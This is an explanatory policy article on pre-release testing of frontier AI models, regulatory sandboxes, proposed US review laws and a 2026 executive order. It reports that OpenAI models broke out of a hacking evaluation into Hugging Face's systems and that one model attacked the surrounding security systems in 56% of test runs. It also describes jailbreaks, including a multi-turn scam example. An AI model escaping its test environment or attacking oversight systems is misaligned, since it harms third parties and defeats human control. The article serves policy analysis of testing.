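# Pre-release testing and regulatory sandboxes for AI models: who tests, how fast, and how to avoid a bottleneck

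## What pre-release testing and regulatory sandboxes are

Pre-release testing checks an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer offers it to the public. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. Policy debates often discuss the two together because both are ways to learn about a new technology before many people depend on it, but they have separate origins. The sandbox comes from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority set out the idea in 2015. Government testing of AI models is newer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, dates from 2023.

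Most of the debate over testing concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest level of ability at the time. A frontier model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model can answer questions, write code or operate other software. Developers don't design these abilities one by one, so they have to look for them after training.

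### From training to the public

A model reaches the public in steps and can be tested at any of them. During training, the developer periodically saves versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 before training ended, some with full safety training and some without it. Early results can change the course of development. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that after testing its upcoming model Astra it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. It then paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The drawback of testing early is that the model keeps changing, so customers may get a different version from the one tested.

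Next, or at the same time, the developer's own staff start to use the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats this internal deployment as a separate stage, with its own benefits and risks and hardly any governance. It also notes that in most of the texts it examined, the word "deploy" can legally cover more than public or commercial release, so a rule that applies "before deployment" may apply before the first employee logs in. The risk at this stage comes from the work the model does. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point to models that write training data, run evaluations and maintain the developer's infrastructure. A faulty or compromised model could introduce weaknesses into code or corrupt the training of its successors. Some developers now run a check before this step. OpenAI's *Safety overview*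 (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the released version of the August model, describes an evaluation of the model's conduct that can block internal use.

Developers usually give selected partners access to a model before the general public, an arrangement known as staged release. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, counts it as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 to be initially withheld entirely from the public. Governments have also asked for staged releases. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model, and opened it to everyone on 9 July.

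At general release, anyone can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can still monitor use, add filters or withdraw the model. It can also sell one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra filters against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant filters and goes only to vetted partners.

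Some developers go further and publish the weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it to remove its refusals and share copies. The developer cannot recall it, so testing can prevent harm only if it happens before publication. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role. If that model's weights had been public, deactivating OpenAI's copy would not have stopped the others.

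### Kinds of test

Ability tests measure what a model can do without its safeguards. Cyber tests are the most developed. AISI built a simulated company network called "Zero Energy", with no human defenders, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from helping with attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the exercise.

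Biological tests measure whether a model would help someone make a weapon. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to predict which altered shells of a virus common in gene therapy would still package their genetic cargo. The task is a harmless stand-in for skills that a weapon designer would need. Anthropic concluded that the model could help with known weapons but stayed below its threshold for novel ones, though it said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. Autonomy tests measure how far a model gets through long tasks without human help. RE-Bench, for example, uses problems from AI research engineering.

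Testers also check whether a model's safeguards hold by trying to talk or trick it into giving forbidden help, a practice called red-teaming. A trick that works is called a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some attacks are spread over many messages. Business Standard describes an Anthropic example in which a user builds up a romance scam question by question, presenting it as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, so only a test of the whole conversation reveals the scam.

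Testers need to measure a model's abilities separately from its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. In a July 2026 test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign, Anthropic used both the finished model and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. The finished model refused. The helpful-only version tried but fell well short, which shows that the model lacked the skill.

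Conduct tests examine what a model does on its own initiative, with no malicious user involved. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from the same hacking evaluation and recorded whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures for simulated conditions, and how well such results predict behaviour after release is disputed.

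### What a tester gets to see

Much of this testing takes place inside the companies. Outside testers include AISI, its small counterpart in the US Commerce Department (called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since), and private testers such as METR, a research organisation that examined Mythos 5 for Anthropic. How much outside testers can learn depends heavily on their access.

At the lowest level of access, a tester has only what is available to everyone. New York State launched a testing centre at Binghamton University in November 2026, and Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that it can study only what companies disclose publicly. Such a tester cannot find a danger before release, and the finished product's filters can hide the model's real abilities.

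*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed scheme for the levels of access above that. With black-box access, the tester sends questions to the unreleased model and reads the answers, ideally also from checkpoints and from a helpful-only version with the filters off. Grey-box access also lets the tester see some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and retrain the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. White-box access gives the tester full access to the model's internal calculations. As of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried white-box access on a model with unpublished weights, so the evidence for its advantages comes from experiments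 with open models.

Testers also receive documents, including the developer's own test results, a description of the training data and the design of the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters along with details of known weaknesses, and the government testers found jailbreaks that the companies then used to strengthen their safeguards. The test window runs from the tester's first access to the planned release. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whereas outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025.

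Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to defeat the filters, and even next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of these risks, for example by letting testers work through an API without giving them the weights. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access is still at the developer's discretion and rarely starts more than a few weeks before launch.

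### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Software engineers use "sandbox" to mean a test environment isolated from other systems so that whatever runs in it can't do harm elsewhere. Reports that a model "escaped its sandbox" use the word in this sense and mean that a technical barrier failed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI made its test environments more isolated.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a firm applies to a regulator and, if admitted, tries its product for a fixed period, often with a limited number of real customers, while officials watch and explain how the rules apply. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) traces the idea from the Financial Conduct Authority's scheme to the European Union's AI Act. The earlier scheme helped firms through unclear rules and was also meant to bring new competitors into the market. Regulatory sandboxes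 are separate from the isolated computing environments that developers also call sandboxes, and neither requires the other.

One scheme can combine the two. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a different work despite the similar title, distinguishes a "core" sandbox, in which the regulator only gives guidance, from an "extended" one, in which technical experts also measure properties such as a system's accuracy and bias. The paper calls the tools for those measurements a technical sandbox.

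### The model and the product built on it

Regulatory sandboxes usually concern a product that uses AI, such as a program that decides on loans or sorts patients by urgency. Pre-release testing concerns the underlying model, which may be used in thousands of such products. A bank regulator wants to know whether the loan program treats applicants fairly under lending law, and learns little about that from testing whether the model can write a cyberattack on a power grid. A model can pass every test for dangerous abilities and still make poor lending decisions.

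A product also changes how its model behaves. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the company's own app, which adds safety instructions to every conversation, than through the API without them. Software that lets a model use tools or work in many steps can also improve its performance without changing its weights. Clearing a model is therefore only a partial check on the products built on it, and a sandbox trial of one product shows almost nothing about the model's other uses. EU law treats products and models separately, with sandboxes for AI systems and a code of practice for general-purpose models.

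### Five positions

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 to make government review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, which is known as deemed clearance.

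The Trump administration prefers voluntary testing by government. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give agencies early access to their models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a framework for testing models' hacking ability by early August. Testing by the UK's AISI is also voluntary, so developers can withhold their models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that AISI would not get new models from either company.

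*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for private testers, who would examine developers much as auditors examine company accounts. The usual proposal for keeping them honest is accreditation, in which a public body certifies that a tester is competent and independent. Illinois has moved in this direction with a law requiring independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Gottheimer objects that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers.

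Regulatory sandboxes are a central feature of the European Union's AI Act. Supporters say they let regulators learn about a technology while firms find out what the law requires of them.

Opponents of any approval before release would let developers launch a model when they judge it ready and hold them accountable afterwards. The Trump administration agrees that approval should not be mandatory, and its order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. California and New York also do not require approval. Their laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

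Much of the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

- Which dangers can a test before release find, and which appear only in use?
- How long does a competent test take, and how many models can reviewers handle before a queue forms?
- Do deadlines, fees and outside laboratories speed up an approval process, and do they make it less thorough?
- Can testers begin on checkpoints, re-examine only what has changed, or leave part of the work to machines?
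- Will developers go on giving access when no law obliges them to?
- Have regulatory sandboxes in finance and other sectors led to better products and faster entry to the market, or mainly helped the firms that regulators admitted?

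## The case for compulsory government review before release

Supporters of compulsory review want a public authority to examine the most powerful models before release and be able to block them. They disagree about who should do this. Gottheimer and Lawler would give the job to the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, while Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give it to the Energy Department. Anthropic, which would itself be subject to the rules, wants private organisations to test the models and a judge to have the power to block a release. All of them think a company shouldn't have the last word on whether its own model is safe to release.

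### Why supporters won't leave the decision to developers

One argument for review before release is that some harm cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) singles out biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make any of these worse, because the harm is "severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled by frontier AI systems". Ordinary product law makes a company pay after the damage, but payment does little for the victims of an epidemic. The damages could also exceed what the company owns, in which case the threat of having to pay deters it less than it should.

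The point is strongest for models with published weights, which nobody can recall. Withdrawing a model from the developer's own servers, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026, doesn't undo everything either, because a user who has already obtained instructions for a weapon keeps them.

Supporters also argue that developers know far more about their models than anyone outside. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants Congress to ask companies under oath which models they are training now, and whether they have withheld any safety test results because they were embarrassing. Outsiders cannot answer either question from published documents. Anthropic concedes in its framework that "Self-assessment is not enough". Gottheimer goes further and wants officials to examine the models themselves, to "make sure we're actually looking at these models before they're deployed", as MeriTalk quotes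 him.

Competition also gives companies a reason to hurry, even if all of them would prefer to go slower, because one that delays a model for another month of tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes Gottheimer's plan alongside a September appeal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei said his company could admit outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of his plan needed coordination across the industry and between governments. He argued that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" and they used the time well, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly.

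Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights campaign group, as saying that the risks will remain without interventions that "actually change the incentives that companies face in what they're testing". She was not arguing for any one bill, but supporters of compulsory review expect a power to refuse release to change those incentives.

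### What the power to refuse changes

A rule requiring approval before release affects what a developer does before it applies. A company might suspect that its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. If the law only punishes harm after release, the company has reasons to avoid thorough testing, which takes time and money and leaves a written record that the company knew. If the law forbids release until an authority is satisfied, the company can't sell the model without enough test evidence. It then has a reason to look for the danger itself and fix what it can before an official finds it. It may also drop a model that it expects the authority to refuse. An authority that seldom refuses anything may therefore still have a large effect, which nobody can measure by counting refusals.

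According to The Decoder, Amodei wants AI models to pass technical inspections before release, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration. Such inspections could work less well for AI models. An aircraft type keeps its design for years, while a developer may change a model's filters, tools and training every few weeks, so the authority must either review each change or decide which ones are too small to matter. Aircraft inspectors also know what to look for from a long record of crashes, while reviewers of AI models have only a few incidents and many predictions to work from.

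Three other conditions matter. Officials must be able to tell a thorough file from a padded one, or companies will learn to pad their files. The threat of refusal must be believable, since a company that expects the authority to give in will prepare less thoroughly. The list of dangers must be well chosen, because developers will put their effort into whatever the authority examines and may neglect the rest.

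Anthropic's framework contains a clause that applies this logic to access. It lists four violations that could justify action by a government agency:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or not qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly;
- the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards running.

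The remedies include fines and a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the fault. Under the third ground, a developer that gave its testers only a few days would put its own next release at risk. It would therefore have a direct interest in allowing more time for testing, which today depends on its goodwill.

### Three proposals

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is the oldest of the three. Gottheimer and Lawler announced theirs on 18 September 2026, almost two months before they introduced it. Anthropic's draft is private, but Politico reported its contents on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarise them.

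| | American AI Security Act (Gottheimer–Lawler) | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley–Blumenthal) | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must submit | Developers of "covered foundation models", before first release and again after substantial modifications | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations | The largest developers. The June framework sets the line at 10²⁵ operations, plus yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion |
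| What they hand over | Access to the model, and information on its training, safety tests and release plans | On request: code, training data, weights and details of the design | Test results and safety plans, with access for evaluators |
| Who tests | The NSA | The Energy Department, with independent assessors where feasible | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| For how long | 30 days, with one extension of 30 | No limit | Periodic reviews, with 72 hours to report an imminent risk |
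| Which dangers | Serious cyber threats; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | A long list, from weapons and loss of control to damage to civil liberties and labour markets | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control |
| What can block release | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release | Refusal to take part or to hand over material | A federal judge's order, at the Commerce Department's request |

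Only Gottheimer's bill is a full approval rule, requiring a review before release and binding the developer to the reviewer's findings. The Commerce Department would write the detailed regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA, so the bill's reach would depend largely on how officials define a "covered" model. The bill lists only dangers from misuse. It omits dangers from models acting on their own initiative, as in the Hugging Face break-in, the incident that most alarmed Congress.

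The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in government testing, but it wouldn't require their models to pass. A developer would have to join an "evaluation program" and give the Energy Department whatever it asks for, including the model's weights. A developer that refused could not release a covered system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department would report the risks it found to the developer and recommend ways to contain them, but the developer could release the model regardless. The bill also doesn't require the tests to be finished before release, so on a plain reading, a company that cooperates fully could release its model on the day it hands over the files.

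Hawley's bill is meant to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including options for certification and licensing, and update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), however, calls the duty to supply information, backed by fines, a de facto regulatory scheme that would be certain to grow into active regulation. It also notes that the bill provides no new money, although the tests must match or exceed the jailbreaking techniques expected of real attackers.

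Anthropic's draft sets the highest bar for stopping a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Mother Jones objects that the threshold would exclude a model likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud doesn't count as a danger however large the losses. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan.

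The draft also looks narrower than the framework on which Anthropic says it is based. Automated AI research, one of the framework's four dangers, is no longer a ground for blocking a model. According to published accounts, the draft also omits the ground that would have penalised developers for giving evaluators too little time. The framework asked Congress not to override state laws unless it enacted federal rules at least as strict as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's spokesperson says that the bill represents the framework's proposals and would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments". That is accurate, but the power would apply only when danger is close, so most models would reach the public without any official looking at them.

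### A model blocked without a review law

In June 2026, without any of these laws in place, the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to end public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models, Anthropic's most advanced, stayed suspended for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis, a legal technology firm called Legion LegalTech sued, and policy experts warned that such improvised action could undermine American leadership in AI. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

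Supporters of a review law can cite the episode as evidence. The government evidently has tools to stop a model, and a statute would at least specify who may use them, on what grounds and with what appeal. Under Anthropic's proposed framework, an agency might have to sue instead of issuing orders, could act only on listed violations and not on its own assessment of risk, and would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* reports that Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism. He had reason to want it, since the administration had barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

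The same events also suggest that a government willing to stretch export law might stretch a review law. Gottheimer's bill makes release depend on recommendations from an intelligence agency, whose reasons may be secret. A developer that thinks a recommendation is mistaken or political would find it hard to contest in public if the evidence cannot be published. How courts could check such decisions matters at least as much as how long the review takes.

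### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. By Wiblin's count, they will hold at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Gottheimer and Hawley bills will lapse before then, because unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends. A similar bill from December 2024 has already lapsed. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office and prohibited the release of risky models (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024).

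Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, though Gottheimer may need a new Republican partner to replace Lawler. Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026), written on 11 November, listed Lawler's seat as undecided with his Democratic opponent ahead. Hawley's idea also appears in a wide-ranging draft from the office of Senator Blackburn, a fellow Republican. The draft has sections on an advanced AI evaluation program and an obligation to take part in it, under the same headings as Hawley's bill.

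Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, gives the most optimistic forecast. He expects a law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models in the first few months of 2027. With 56 seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for delaying a bill indefinitely. He also thinks the Republicans' election defeat could lead Trump to change advisers and sign a bill he would have refused a year earlier.

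The veto makes this forecast hard to accept. Overriding it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who wants stricter rules than Hashim describes, thinks a strong standalone bill is unlikely at the present level of concern. He guesses that passing one would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in. In his June order, Trump rejected compulsory approval, and CNA reports that he has since dismissed calls to slow the technology as the work of "negative forces". Hashim's forecast depends on Trump changing his mind, and he had shown no sign of doing so by November.

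Public opinion favours regulation in general. Wiblin cites a survey in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slowed development. Such survey questions don't cover who should do the testing, and Democrats are divided on it. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* lists proposals ranging from federal technical standards to a charter for AI firms modelled on the one for banks. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to that committee in 2025, so a new version would probably come before a chair who favours outside auditors over a government laboratory.

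A smaller law may come first. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported in September that her sources saw only one bill with a chance of passing before 2027, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting. Wiblin thinks incident-reporting requirements and whistleblower protections might already have enough support in Congress to override a veto. Congress could also attach measures to the annual defence and spending bills, which a president cannot easily reject. The first measure he suggests attaching is funding for CAISSI, which would expand the government's capacity to test models without making testing compulsory.

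Congressional committees can also seek the information that supporters want without new legislation. According to the National Law Review, leading House Democrats have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a report that the party was preparing a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. A subpoena can force a company to disclose tests it has already run, but it cannot require new tests before the next release.

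### Where the argument depends on good and quick tests

The argument from irreversible harm depends most on the quality of the tests. A review before release prevents an epidemic only if it reveals that the model could help cause one. If the tests miss the danger, the public gets the same model a month or two later and may trust it too much because the government cleared it. Tests also take time to build. AISI's simulated company network took five months, while Gottheimer's bill allows 60 days for a review. The NSA would therefore need a stock of finished tests under his bill, and would have to replace them as models learned to pass.

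A test at the point of release could not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models did it during an evaluation inside the company. Gottheimer's review would begin before a model's first release, but by then the model may have been working on its developer's own systems for months. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill could apply earlier. It defines release as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, but it requires anyone who has taken steps to start a large enough training run to take part. The Energy Department could therefore ask for material during training, though it might not have the staff to do so.

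The argument that developers know more about their models than the government does depends less on good tests. Officials can learn something from a developer's training records and internal results even if the government runs no tests of its own, and requiring developers to hand these over need not delay a release if the documents arrive early. But the government needs officials who can understand them, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department 90 days and no new money to set up its program. The bill would also create a new danger, because a department that held several companies' weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Under Anthropic's framework, anyone with privileged access to a model should protect it in proportion to the damage a theft could cause, which would also cost money.

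The argument about competition depends least on what the tests find. If every developer has to wait 30 days, none loses ground by waiting, even if the review finds nothing. This holds only if the waits are equal. Once models queue for a limited number of reviewers, an early place in the queue becomes a commercial advantage, and companies will compete for it. The rule also applies only to companies that American law can reach, and a developer in another country can publish weights that Americans download the same day. Gottheimer's companion bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese models with published weights off government devices but not other devices.

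Amodei was asking for a year or two, and Wiblin wants companies to have time to study how their models behave and to check the work those models do. A review of 30 or 60 days provides little of that time. Developers could also submit each model earlier and train its successor during the review, in which case the rule would shift release dates without slowing the race much.

Deemed clearance limits the delay a slow reviewer can cause, which is probably why industry can tolerate Gottheimer's bill. It also makes safety depend on the reviewer's budget. If Congress passed the bill and then gave the NSA too few people to finish its reviews, the most dangerous models would probably be the first to go through unexamined, since they would need the longest tests. Opponents could therefore undermine the law by underfunding the reviews, without having to repeal it.

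## The case for voluntary testing by government institutes

Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days with a model before its release. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review of the same length. It added this review to older agreements under which developers let two government institutes, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, test their models. The case for voluntary testing is that agreements already provide much of what a review law is meant to provide, and do so sooner.

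### What agreements offer

Voluntary testing can begin once an institute and a developer agree to it, without waiting for legislation. AISI started in November 2023 without a statute, and the US centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The centre later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, whereas terms set by statute would have needed an amendment. Congress passed no review bill between those first agreements and May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards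 and Technology (NIST).

Developers may also share more when testing is voluntary. NIST reports that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. A law could require the same access, but a reluctant company could contest each request, and its engineers would have little reason to help officials interpret an odd result. A voluntary agreement can also bind the tester to confidentiality terms the company has negotiated.

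Government institutes can draw on classified knowledge that private testers usually lack. A private tester can check whether a model writes a working attack on a software flaw, but an intelligence agency may also know whether a foreign service is already using that flaw. Classified knowledge can also help testers judge answers about biological weapons, because the danger of an answer depends on which steps real weapons programmes failed at. The US agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the government take part through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce.

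None of this is a reason to sign for a developer that has something to hide. Still, five of the largest American developers have signed, though neither announcement named Meta, which also trains frontier models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first agreements left out some frontier developers and made no provision for publishing results.

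### What the institutes have done

AISI has the longer public record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use its open-source testing software, Inspect, as do independent testers, including some in the United States. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

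The two institutes have also tested the same model. In the weeks before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff tried to break its safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting the model to give many kinds of help it is meant to refuse.

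These are respectable results, but the figures come from the institutes, their governments or the developers. Outsiders can't tell from the number of vulnerabilities found how many the testers missed, or how many the developer would have found alone.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a scheme for testing frontier models.

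The first step is a classified benchmark of a model's hacking ability. Secrecy makes sense because a published benchmark would show foreign services which attacks American officials worry about, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But secrecy also means a developer may not know exactly what its model has to do to cross the threshold. Officials may share their assessments with developers, but only "as appropriate".

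The NSA's director then sets the threshold and decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others. A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. The decision depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

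The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period comes before the first step of a staged release, and the public may have to wait much longer. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer five and still take part. The order has no equivalent of Gottheimer's deemed clearance because developers don't need clearance to release a model. In return for access, the government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property and guard against leaks by its own staff.

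The government and the developer also choose the trusted partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first. Because a place on that list is valuable, officials could use it to reward or punish companies. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that the provision could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

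The last part of section 3 reassured industry by providing that nothing in the section may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The wording is narrower than many summaries of it, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that other laws give government departments, and the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic ten days later.

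The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems would attract attackers. The order provides no new money, so agencies have to carry it out with existing funds.

### From 90 days to 30

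An early unsigned draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware. By May the draft made the review voluntary but allowed the government up to 90 days to complete it. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, raised concerns. Trump said he didn't want the government to slow down innovation.

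*Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* (LaCasse) cites a Politico report that the administration was split into three camps. Sacks wanted as few obstacles to developers as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed for tighter restrictions on models such as Claude Mythos, which he feared foreign adversaries could turn into weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models, and the signed order largely follows their plan.

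Some people in industry had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The only other notable change BGR found between the May draft and the signed text was the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for the tech industry but thought Sacks had lost the larger fight, since Trump had signed practically the same document. He said industry still feared that a voluntary system would later become compulsory.

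OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Published accounts describe a bargain between officials and companies, but don't explain how 14, 30 or 90 days compares with how long a competent test takes.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework, so little beyond the order itself is publicly known.

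CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still secret. Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. The center's Tim Harper said the public has "a right to know" how the government interprets the law.

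The good reasons for keeping the benchmark secret don't obviously apply to the procedure. Foreign hackers would gain little from learning how long reviews usually take or what happens when reviewers find something alarming. The secrecy also weakens the case for voluntary testing, which depends on developers taking part. Outsiders know about Astra because OpenAI chose to mention it, but they can't tell which other models the government has examined.

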